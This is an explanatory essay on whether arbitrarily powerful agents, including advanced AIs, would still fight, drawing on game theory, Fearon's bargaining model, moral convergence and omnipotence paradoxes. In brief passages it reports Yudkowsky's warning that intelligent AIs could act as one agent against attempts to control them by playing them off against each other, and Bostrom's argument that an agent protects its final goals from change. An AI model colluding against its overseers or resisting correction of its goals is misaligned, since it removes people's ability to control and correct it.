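# Whether conflict between wills persists in arbitrarily powerful intelligences

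## What the claim says, and three meanings of conflict

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a state, or possibly a machine. The outcomes it tries to bring about are its goal, or in older language its will. Agents with different goals sometimes fight. Much human fighting seems to have curable causes, such as people misjudging each other's strength or being unable to tell whether a promise will hold. Game theorists and philosophers of agency study whether agents without such handicaps would still fight. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because they expect machines to become much more capable than people. The extreme case is the arbitrarily powerful agent, whose speed, memory and resources are limited only by logic and physics.

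One answer is that struggle is inherent to agency. Wolf Tivy gave this answer in Palladium magazine in 2023, predicting that the new life arising from self-improving machines "would run on the same old law of everlasting struggle". He reasons that no mind or state can fully unify itself, and he names war, death and politics among the parts of the human condition that will outlast AI.

The opposite answer is that able enough agents will always find a way to settle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds a version of it. "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent," he writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, as a warning to anyone who hopes to control AIs by playing them off against each other. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined a name for the general idea, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis": sufficiently advanced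 AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

These look like flat contradictions. How far they really are depends on what "conflict" means, and on how many agents the claim is about.

### Two agents and a star

Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, found that management scholars used "conflict" to mean the conditions that lead to a quarrel, the feelings of the people in it, their awareness of it, or their behaviour towards each other. He thought it pointless to argue over which of these is "really" conflict, and treated them as possible stages of one episode, which may stop before anyone becomes hostile. His distinction between conditions and behaviour matters a great deal for the present question. Feelings matter less, since an arbitrarily powerful agent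 might have none.

Suppose two agents, A and B, want the same star. A wants to dismantle it for building material, while B wants to leave it burning and run a computer on its light. Each would rather have the star than let the other have it. They have **opposed goals**, which means only that they rank some outcomes in opposite order.

Their disagreement alone doesn't determine what either of them does. Suppose the star is too far away for either to ever reach. They still disagree about what should become of it, but it would waste fuel to send a ship towards it or to stop the other's ship.

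If the star were within reach of both agents, each would have reason to build faster engines, post guards and exaggerate its strength. This is **rivalry**, in which each agent has reason to spend effort on getting its way against the other. Hobbes gave the classic condition for it in the seventeenth century, when he described two men who desire the same thing "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy". The difference between opposed goals and rivalry also matters for measuring conflict. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a measure in 1970, and *Conflict, interest and strategy*, a later paper on simple two-player games, criticises it for capturing only how far the players' interests clash. How likely they are to act on the clash also depends on each player's strategic position, so a theory of conflict needs to cover both interests and strategic position.

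Rivalry need not end badly. A and B might agree, before launching anything, that A will take 60% of the star's mass and B will keep the rest alight. Each would still prefer the whole star and would take it if the other stopped paying attention. But there may be no other available outcome that both would prefer. Suppose instead that they fight, scattering half the star into space, and A ends up with 30% and B with 20%. The 60–40 split would have given each of them twice as much. This is **costly conflict**, in which the parties reach one outcome although another was available that they all prefer.

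In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton defines costly conflict in nearly these words and adds that the test applies after the fact. An agent can therefore gamble with good reason that the other side will back down, lose, and end up in a costly conflict without having made any mistake.

### The same quarrel as a game

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose, has exact terms for this. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to share the star or try to grab it, without seeing the other's decision. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

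| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A grabs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives these numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the subject; only the star is new. They are values of each agent's utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that agent ranks higher. If only the ranking matters, any numbers in the same order will do. When chance is involved, the sizes of the gaps matter too, because an agent then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. Even then, the numbers don't allow comparisons between agents. A's 3 is better for A than A's 2, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is better than B's 2.

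An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds up, and picks the action with the highest total. Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will share. Then

- sharing is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p* to A;
- grabbing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Grabbing is better for A by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so A does not need a good estimate of what B will do. The same calculation holds for B, so both grab.

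That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. If A alone switched to sharing, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, since either player could go from 2 to 3 by grabbing. Yet both prefer mutual sharing to mutual grabbing. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and mutual grabbing is the only outcome in the table that is not. Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness, so the lopsided outcomes count as efficient. Two agents who calculate perfectly therefore reach the only outcome that is costly conflict.

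Extra computing power would not help A and B here, because they would only reach the same answer faster. Changing the payoffs would help, for instance by letting them sign a contract that punishes grabbing. Much of the dispute about powerful agents is over whether great power brings the means to change the game.

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. No outcome is better for both players than any other, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient and costly conflict cannot occur, even though the players' goals are completely opposed. The same can be true of pure spite. If A wants only for B to fail, then even when a war ruins both of them, there may be no alternative that both would have preferred. Clifton treats this as conflict that is not costly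 by the agents' own standards, and thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely on their face. An onlooker who valued the star might still consider the conflict costly.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, classifies virtually all strategic interactions of practical interest as mixed. It uses "conflict" for any outcome of such an interaction that is not Pareto-efficient. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as the overfishing of a lake by people who feel no hostility toward each other.

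Agents can miss a better outcome even when their goals don't clash. The survey calls this miscoordination and illustrates it with a driving experiment. One language model was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, even though both were trying to let the ambulance through. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is very weak by present standards, and they had not agreed on a convention beforehand. An argument that powerful minds will sometimes fail to coordinate is therefore not enough to show that their wills conflict.

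### Absolute and relative power

"More powerful" can mean more powerful than before or more powerful than the other side. When both sides grow, each can become more powerful than before without gaining on the other. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight for the star is its share of the combined strength, *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each side has a strength of 1, A's chance is one half. If both become a thousand times stronger, it is 1000/2000, which is still one half.

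Hobbes based his account of enmity on this kind of equality. People of roughly equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing, neither has reason to yield. The argument depends only on their relative ability, so if it holds for people, it should also hold for far more powerful beings who are roughly equal to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a similar point by noting that adults may be able to stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

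If only one side grows, the rivalry may well end, even though neither agent has changed its mind about the star. At strengths of 1000 and 1, B's chance of winning is 1 in 1001, so B would do better to save its fuel. People who say that power ends conflict sometimes have this case in mind, but we can learn little from it about two agents that grow together. The lopsided case may also not be the normal one in the long run. If physics limits technology, any two agents that reach the limit have the same technology and can differ only in what they own.

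Absolute power can matter even when both sides gain equally. A thousandfold gain for both might put ten thousand more stars within reach, which would satisfy an agent that needs one star but not one that wants as many as possible. Greater power also changes the tools available. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI systems could search a wider range of possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators, but it also predicts new methods of coercion and extortion. It says that miscoordination should tend to shrink as agents become more capable, but that conflict may lead to worse outcomes as they do, because what the agents want is in tension with what would be good for them jointly. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it rightly puts the burden on anyone who thinks that growth on both sides brings peace to say what in particular that growth changes.

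### Some would, most would, all must

The claim that conflict persists also comes in different strengths, and they call for different kinds of argument.

The weakest version is that *some* arbitrarily powerful agents would fight, so one coherent example is enough to establish it. A pair of spiteful agents would do, but this builds the conflict into their goals. A more interesting example is a pair with ordinary goals who fight even though it leaves both worse off by their own standards. Clifton defends a claim of this strength, that AGIs may sometimes end up in costly conflict even if they are extremely capable. Refuting the weak version would require a proof that covers every possible pair of agents in every possible situation. Such proofs rely on premises, such as that both sides can make binding promises, and a defender of the weak version only has to find one pair for whom a premise fails.

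The claim that *most* arbitrarily powerful agents would fight is about frequency, so neither a proof that conflict is possible nor a single counterexample can settle it. Assessing it requires knowing what goals such agents are likely to have, how they came to have them, how often they meet as equals, and what is at stake when they do. Evidence about evolution, training and the behaviour of existing systems is relevant, but its weakness is that every agent observed so far is far less powerful than physics allows.

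The strongest version is that conflict *must* persist between all agents, however powerful. To prove this, one would have to derive conflict from what it is to be an agent, or from some law of logic or nature that no agent escapes. Observing that every known state and mind has been divided is not enough, and a single pair that lives in peace would refute the claim. Two agents with identical utility functions who can talk to each other look like such a pair, since one can announce a plan and the other follow it, and neither has any reason to lie. A defender might reply that the claim covers only agents with different goals. If conflict means opposed goals, the claim is then true almost by definition, and it implies nothing about fighting. The other reply is that such harmony could not last, because agents that start out united will drift or split. Tivy makes this claim, which is substantial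 and needs its own support.

Once we distinguish the senses of conflict and the strengths of the claim, the opening statements overlap more than they seemed to. Yudkowsky says that able agents *can* probably act as one, and Dafoe's hypothesis is also about what they are capable of. Agents with a superb capacity for cooperation might still sometimes fail to use it, so both statements are consistent with Clifton's claim that some would fight. Tivy expects war only occasionally, but he thinks competition, which is conflict in the sense of rivalry, is permanent. Here the disagreement is real, because a group that behaved as a single agent would have no reason to devote resources to its members' struggles with each other.

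## Whether greater knowledge and power would bring goals into agreement

Rivalry requires opposed goals, so if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to want the same outcomes, powerful agents would have nothing to fight over, and questions about bargaining and trust would hardly arise.

The hope that greater knowledge would bring goals into agreement goes back to Plato, according to Charles Randall Paul's *Teleomachy* (2018), a talk on conflict over ultimate purposes. On this view, anyone who knew the full truth in its full context would behave well, so our basic trouble is ignorance. The argument needs three premises.

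1. One ranking of outcomes is correct for every agent.
2. An agent that knew everything would know that ranking.
3. An agent that knows the correct ranking wants whatever it puts first.

It follows that agents who knew everything would all want the same outcomes.

The first premise is stronger than it seems, because it requires every agent to give up any special concern for itself. Most people care far more about having enough to eat themselves than about whether strangers do. Two agents who share this attitude have the same kind of goal, yet each wants the last loaf for itself. So the correct ranking can't refer to whoever is doing the ranking.

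Paul rejects the third premise, siding with Dostoevsky, who thought people were free to do evil for no reason. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives other reasons to doubt the premise. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that stealing is wrong necessarily makes a person more averse to stealing. If it doesn't, a society could learn the moral truth and carry on as before, much as many people believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. If it does, people who suspect that acting on the truth would be against their interests may prefer not to learn it. An agent that already knows everything can't avoid learning the truth, but it could still know the truth without being motivated to act on it.

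There may also be no correct ranking to find. Agreement would then have to come from reflection, with each agent resolving its inconsistencies and following the arguments until all reach the same view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this unlikely, because agents must also choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument. Even two agents who became classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, might disagree about which of a vast range of possible experiences are the happiest.

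Greater knowledge would end some quarrels. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better forecasts would settle that. But greater power could start new ones. Today a person who values only pleasure and a person who values only satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. With the power to design a life in every detail, the first might create a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and the second would see little point in that. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare present moral views to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are close together now but may be far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards one destination, which a believer in the first premise would deny. Still, it is a good reason not to treat present agreement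 as evidence of later agreement.

### Learning what to want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies the Platonic conclusion. His **orthogonality thesis** holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His best-known example is a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and turns people into paperclips without malice. The thesis depends largely on his definition of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A planner needs some end to plan for, but its skill doesn't determine which one. Another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, imagines a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

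This is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, able minds need not agree, but it doesn't tell us how often they would differ. That depends on how they come by their goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the process of acquiring a complicated goal would push a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, towards ethics. He is playing devil's advocate, and takes most of his premises from Bostrom:

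1. Nobody can write out a complex goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.
2. The machine therefore has to learn its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake.
3. It does so by looking for the version of the goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. Coherence extends over time, so the machine's present plans have to fit the goals of its future self.
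5. Software can copy and split itself, so no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant. The machine must cohere with both.
6. The same relation runs backwards. The machine descends from its designers' purposes, and they wanted *useful* paperclips.
7. No sharp line separates the designers' purposes from other people's either. The machine ends up seeking coherence among the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

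The third step faces a difficulty that goes back to Hume. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen replies that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. For the fourth step, he borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and so books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She also knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen finds it more natural to see Hortense as two agents in conflict than as one agent with an odd preference.

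The last three steps look weakest. Two things can differ greatly without a sharp line between them, and an agent's concern for a goal could weaken as its connection to that goal grows more remote. Learning what others want is also different from wanting it for them. A general who studies the enemy's aims gets a more coherent picture of the war without adopting those aims. Even if every step held, two machines might still disagree. Petersen grants that exactly how coherence reasoning works is unsettled. Machines that weighed everyone's goals differently could each have a fair claim to be ethical and still conflict over a resource such as a star.

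Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of about 30%, since it depends on all of his premises being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If a programmer could specify one paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, a machine might maximise copies of it without having to learn anything about its goal. So his argument probably doesn't refute orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. His better point is that a mind that learns its goal from others may well end up with a goal closer to theirs than a mind that starts with a fixed one.

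### What to do next

Agents might agree to end hunger and disease, then disagree about what to do afterwards. Paul, who founded an organisation for diplomacy between religious rivals, calls conflict over ultimate purposes **teleomachy**. He expects technology to produce superhuman beings who lack nothing and still have to decide "what do we do next". His model is the Mormon story of a council in heaven, where beings went to war over whose plan to follow even though they were not poor and were in the presence of a loving God.

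A sacred story is evidence only for people who accept it, and Paul describes his own reading of the war as speculation. But his talk also contains an argument that doesn't depend on the story. Any two persons have had different experiences, so they will have different ideas about what would be good to do next. If they undertake one joint project at a time, somebody's project has to wait. Paul considers the objection that waiting doesn't matter in eternity, and answers that not being chosen still hurts and that envy can overcome love.

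Agents without feelings could be indifferent to that. But if physics limits them, they have another reason to mind, because stars use up their fuel while they wait. The argument also applies only if the project is a joint one. If A and B can carry out their own plans separately, they don't have to agree on an order.

Paul believes that gods most value love freely given by someone they cannot command, and that power can't supply it. If he is right, two gods could each want to be the one a third god loves most, and no technology would let both succeed.

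He sorts relations between agents into five kinds:

- An **enemy** wants to eliminate or silence you.
- An **antagonist** uses coercion as an enemy would, but you don't yet know whether the motive is malice or self-defence.
- An **agonist** disagrees with you deeply and tries to convert you, with respect and without force or threats.
- An **ally** shares your interests but may not care about you at all.
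- A **friend** cares about you loyally and will sacrifice a great deal for what you see as your good.

Paul hopes that people who differ over ultimate purposes will learn to see each other as agonists instead of antagonists, in a contest of persuasion that he expects to last for ever. Agonists have opposed goals, and they are also rivals, though gentle ones, because each spends effort trying to persuade the other. They need not end up in damaging conflict. Some may even value the contest itself, and would be no better off if it were called off. Paul ends with a passage in which defeat by a worthy opponent is better than victory by forfeit. His argument therefore supports the view that disagreement and rivalry will last, but it gives no reason to think that war is unavoidable, and he plainly doesn't think it is.

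Persuasion might work less well on a very capable agent than on people. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, since a future self with different goals wouldn't carry out the present ones. Such an agent would listen to an opponent's facts but resist any attempt to change its goals. Two such agents could debate forever without either changing its goals, so they would need some way of living with the disagreement.

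### When abundance helps

Plenty can bring agreement, but only for some goals. Suppose A and B can either split a number of stars evenly or let one of them have everything. A's stake in the dispute is the utility of having all the stars minus the utility of having half. If they disagree about a single star that they can't split, A's stake is the difference in utility between getting its way and not getting its way.

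| What A wants | A's stake with 10 stars | A's stake with 10 million stars |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stars, with no use for more | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| As many stars as possible, each worth as much as the last | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 million − 5 million = 5 million |
| More stars than B (1 for more, ½ for a tie) | 1 − ½ = ½ | 1 − ½ = ½ |
| One particular star dismantled, when B wants it left burning (1 or 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

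Each goal has its own scale, so the numbers can be compared only across a row. Abundance ends the dispute for the agent that wants ten stars, but it gives the agent that values every star equally more to gain from winning. Many goals lie between these two. If an agent gains the same amount of utility each time its holdings double, then taking everything instead of half is always worth one doubling, so its stake stays the same however many stars there are.

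Having more stars doesn't in itself satisfy an agent that only wants to outrank another agent, B. If B likewise only wants to outrank the first agent, the game is zero-sum, so they will always be rivals, but their conflict can't leave both worse off by their own standards. It can if they also want stars for other purposes, because both can then waste stars on a race that doesn't change their ranks.

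Most people have several of these goals at once. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make whoever directs society millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. They would then quickly satisfy some wants and spend most of their wealth on the wants that fade most slowly. Those might be generous, or they might equally be for 2,000 years of bliss instead of 1,000, galaxies as collector's items, or bigger art installations than a rival's. Abundance would therefore end many of today's quarrels, but it would leave rich agents acting mostly on the goals that abundance doesn't satisfy.

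MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. They say this only weakly suggests that vast wealth won't make people altruistic, and billionaires have far less wealth than agents who own galaxies would.

If wealth changes which wants matter, the timing of a bargain between agents also matters. While agents are poor, each can get most of what it wants from goods that soon satisfy it. Once those wants are met, the desire for more of everything remains, and it is much harder to satisfy.

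Agents with different goals can sometimes do better by trading than by splitting resources evenly. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a majority wants a pleasant and fairly familiar utopia, while a small group wants as much wellbeing as possible, no matter where it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could together create beings who have both.

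MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in such bargains than in everyone coming to agree. They think that a minority with the right values, perhaps as small as one in a million, might achieve a future close to the best possible through trade. This would require certain conditions, including that nobody can profit from threats. Trade works because each side knows what the other values, but an extortionist can use the same knowledge. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her.

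Trade doesn't bring goals into agreement, and it offers little benefit when both sides value every unit of resources equally and each needs those resources in a different form. In another of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act worships both gods at once. So agents with similar goals may have less to offer each other than agents with very different ones.

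Annie and Bob can at least divide the temples between them. If Annie wanted *nobody* to worship Bob's god, their goals would contradict each other, and no division of temples would satisfy both. They could take turns, as A and B could by letting the star burn for a billion years before dismantling it. Or one could give way in return for something else, unless that agent cares about nothing else.

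### Two omnipotent wills

Theologians have long studied the case of two omnipotent beings whose wills conflict. Suppose one wills that a star burn tomorrow and the other wills that it not burn. They can't both succeed. If one does, the other has failed to bring about something possible, and so seems not to be omnipotent. If neither succeeds, neither seems to be omnipotent. The argument requires only that the two beings could disagree, even if they never do. Medieval Muslim theologians called it *tamanu'*, or mutual hindrance, and used it to show that there is only one God. Duns Scotus gave a Christian version.

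The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives the example of two supposedly omnipotent beings, one trying to move a feather and the other trying to keep it still. It defines omnipotence as power that no being could exceed, and power as ability plus opportunity. Because power requires opportunity, neither being counts as omnipotent merely because it could have had its way if the other had not interfered.

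One can accept that at most one of the two intelligences is omnipotent. Their unequal power then settles the conflict in favor of the stronger one, without changing what either wants.

Perhaps the two necessarily agree. Richard Swinburne (1988) took up the question in *Could There be More Than One God?*, and Howard-Snyder (2015) reads him as believing in three Gods, one for each person of the Trinity. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his view, each person necessarily knows everything and is morally perfect, so they never disagree about a fact or a duty. This is the Platonic argument with its premises guaranteed. But morality may leave some choices open. If moving a feather and keeping it still are equally good, perfect knowledge and goodness don't determine which to will, and the two could still clash.

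The objection shows that agreement isn't *necessary*, but the clash needn't be deep. If neither being has any other reason to prefer its own option, either could give way without losing anything, and their problem is closer to that of the drivers who pulled over to different sides for an ambulance. Graham Oppy raises a worse problem in another essay called *Omnipotence*. A being that is unable to do wrong can do less than a similar being that is morally indifferent, and no being can do everything an omnipotent being can and more. So if essential goodness is what guarantees that the two beings agree, neither of them is omnipotent.

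The beings might instead divide the world, with one ruling the stars and the other the planets. If neither has power outside its own domain, both fail Oppy's test, since a being with power over both domains would surpass them. If each keeps its full power but promises to stay out of the other's domain, a clash is still possible, so the original argument still applies.

Mele and Smith argue in *The New Paradox of the Stone* (1988) that two omnipotent beings could exist without having to agree. In their example, Fred wants to move a stone and Barney wants to hold it in place. Aquinas held that even omnipotence doesn't extend to the logically impossible. Moving a stone that an omnipotent being wills to hold still is impossible, so Fred's failure to move it doesn't count against his omnipotence, and the same reasoning applies to Barney. Both fail, and the stone moves or stays put without anything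 causing it to. The solution also covers contradictory aims. If Fred wants to destroy the stone and Barney wants to preserve it, it will either vanish or survive, but neither of them will have caused the outcome.

Mele and Smith admit that two omnipotent beings who were always at odds could accomplish less than an ordinary person. "Their problem lies in their aspirations," they write. Baillie and Hagen object, in *There cannot be two omnipotent beings*, that this reasoning would force us to call an utterly powerless being omnipotent. The objection seems serious, because if a being can fail at anything and still count as omnipotent when another will made the task impossible, it's hard to say what omnipotence enables it to do.

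A deadlock can also favour one side. Oppy describes two beings so arranged that whenever their wills clash, events go on as if neither had willed anything. If A and B are in that position, and A wills that the star be dismantled while B wills that it go on burning, the star burns on and B gets what it wanted. Equal power therefore doesn't guarantee equal results, because the outcome also depends on what would have happened anyway.

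This argument doesn't prove that two finite equals can't coexist, or that they must fight. The contradiction arises only because an omnipotent being, by definition, can't be too weak for a possible task. An arbitrarily powerful agent still has limits, and an equal opponent is one of them. If well-matched twins hold each other motionless in an arm-wrestling match, it follows only that neither is strong enough to win. It is still true that no amount of power will let one side bring about *p* while the other brings about not-*p*. But finite agents may each win with some probability or settle for part of what they want, and fighting takes resources they could use for something else. That gives them a reason to seek a settlement, which two omnipotent beings would not have, since they would lose nothing by fighting.

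## Why rational agents should prefer a settlement to a fight

Fighting uses up ships, fuel and time, and it may damage what the two sides are fighting over. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, under broad conditions, these losses guarantee that there is a settlement two rational opponents would both prefer to war.

Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Then

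- fighting is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a* = *p* − *a* to A;
- fighting is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

Suppose they divide the prize peacefully, with a share *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. A does better than by fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B does better if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. So both do better than by fighting if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the **bargaining range**. Its width is *a* + *b*, their combined losses from fighting, unless the limits of 0 and 1 cut it short.

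Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 1, A wins with probability *p* = 0.6, and fighting loses A *a* = 0.1 and B *b* = 0.15. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75. These settlements exist because fighting destroys 0.25 of the prize's value, which the two sides could have divided between them.

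Both sides expect to gain from this war, in the sense that each would rather fight than walk away with nothing. Fearon argues that this doesn't explain why rational states fight, as many scholars had thought it did, because each side could also have a share of the prize without fighting. He makes the same objection to Kenneth Waltz's argument that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when a settlement would leave both better off. Similarly, opposed goals and the absence of a higher authority aren't enough to show that powerful agents must fight, because they don't explain why the agents would reject a settlement.

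### What the result assumes

The costs must be positive, because if neither side lost anything by fighting, the range would shrink to the single point *x* = *p*. Fearon measures the costs relative to the stakes, so the same losses count for less when the prize is larger. For an agent that values every star equally, losing ten stars is a cost of 0.1 if the prize is a hundred stars, and one millionth if the prize is ten million. The range can therefore become very narrow when the prize is vast, though it never closes.

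The argument assumes that neither side loves risk, meaning that each likes half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Aversion to risk makes settlement easier. Suppose fighting wastes nothing and the odds are even, but each agent's utility is the square root of its share. Fighting then has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. A certain quarter of the prize also has a utility of 0.5, so both agents prefer any split that gives each more than a quarter to fighting.

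The parties must also be unitary, so that whoever decides to fight also suffers the losses. Suppose A is a state whose ruler keeps the winnings while the soldiers die. For the ruler *a* is 0, so the range of settlements both sides would accept is 0.6 to 0.75 instead of 0.5 to 0.75. If the war itself benefits the ruler, perhaps by keeping him in office, *a* is negative. At *a* = −0.2 he will accept no less than 0.8, but B will concede at most 0.75, so no settlement is possible. Fearon leaves such cases out of his analysis, though he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. They would also matter for machines if a powerful agent could have factions.

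Finally, there must be one true value of *p*. The two sides may estimate it differently, for instance because each conceals its strength, and that can keep them from finding the range. But if they are rational, they should still know the range exists.

### What power does to the range

Power enters this model only through *p*, *a* and *b*, so "more powerful" has no single effect on the terms of peace.

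| Case | *p* | *a* | *b* | Fighting is worth, to A and B | Shares for A that beat fighting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Both learn to fight cheaply | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.599, 0.399 | 0.599 to 0.601 |
| Both acquire ruinous weapons | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.4, −0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| A becomes far stronger | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989, 0 | 0.989 to 1 |

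If two agents grow in power together, each one's odds of winning a war against the other stay the same. If their growth lets them fight precisely and with few losses, only a narrow range of settlements is better for both than war. If it makes war so ruinous that each would rather get nothing than fight, they have many more settlements they could both accept, but also more to bargain over.

In the last row, A must get at least 0.989, so B can keep at most 0.011. Fighting is worth nothing to B, so it has no reason to refuse, even though this settlement amounts to surrender.

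Whether that ends the conflict depends on what "conflict" means. It prevents a fight that would have left both sides worse off. But their goals are as opposed as before, and A gets what it would probably have taken by force, without the losses of fighting. Someone who thinks struggle is permanent could fairly say that the treaty only records who would have won. This is true to some extent of every settlement in the model, since A's share must lie between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Because the terms depend on each side's odds of winning a war, both also have a reason to improve their odds, so rivalry can continue under the treaty.

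In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell points out that, by this logic, an agent that knows exactly what its opponent would gain by fighting always does better to concede enough to avoid the fight, however much that is. In the first example, B can offer A 0.5 or slightly more and keep nearly 0.5, about twice what it could expect from war. Powell doubts that this fits 1939. British leaders made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted, and chose to fight once they were fairly sure. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him. Powell grants that some uncertainty remained on both sides, and this is only one case, but it counts against the idea that opponents who understood each other perfectly would always make peace.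 Powell thinks that something other than ignorance must explain such wars, for example an inability to rely on any bargain.

### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. Suppose only one of the two agents can have the star. A's share must then be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.75. B would rather fight for its 0.25 than let A have the star, and A would rather fight for its 0.5 than let B have it.

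Fearon accepts that a dispute over something indivisible could make war rational, but he doubts that many disputes are like this. The loser can be compensated with money or concessions on another issue, the two sides can take turns, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns as king. Probably nobody suggested it, because it would have outraged everyone at home. The obstacle was a convention about kings that a different society might not have had.

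Powell takes the reply about lotteries further. War over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, but one in which both sides incur losses by fighting. If A and B instead draw lots for the whole star, with a 60% chance for A, their expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 from fighting. The differences, 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, are the losses each avoids by not going to war.

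The same reply works for agents that love risk. Suppose each agent values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the prize is worth a quarter of the whole. A, who expects 0.5 from war, would demand a share of at least 0.71, and B, who expects 0.25, would demand at least 0.5. Those demands add up to more than the whole prize, so no division would satisfy both. Yet both would still prefer drawing lots to war, which is also a lottery but brings losses. Fearon's assumptions that the prize is divisible and that the agents don't love risk are therefore unnecessary if the agents can draw lots and abide by the result.

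The difficulty is getting the loser to abide by the draw. If B loses, it gets nothing by complying and 0.25 by fighting, so it has every reason to fight. The same would be true of A if it lost. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. He therefore classes indivisibility as a problem of keeping bargains and not as a separate cause of war. An ordinary split doesn't have this problem, at least while the odds stay the same. If A holds 0.6 of a divisible prize and B holds 0.4, each has more than it could expect from a new war, so peace doesn't depend on a promise from either.

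### A list of everything that can go wrong

Fearon concludes that rational, unitary states can miss the bargaining range in essentially two ways. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. Clifton offers a longer list, meant to cover every way in which expected-utility maximisers can end up in costly conflict:

1. Some agent has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and can't or won't disclose it.
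2. The agents can't commit themselves to an outcome that they all prefer, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
3. They can't divide the prize and have no way of drawing lots for it.
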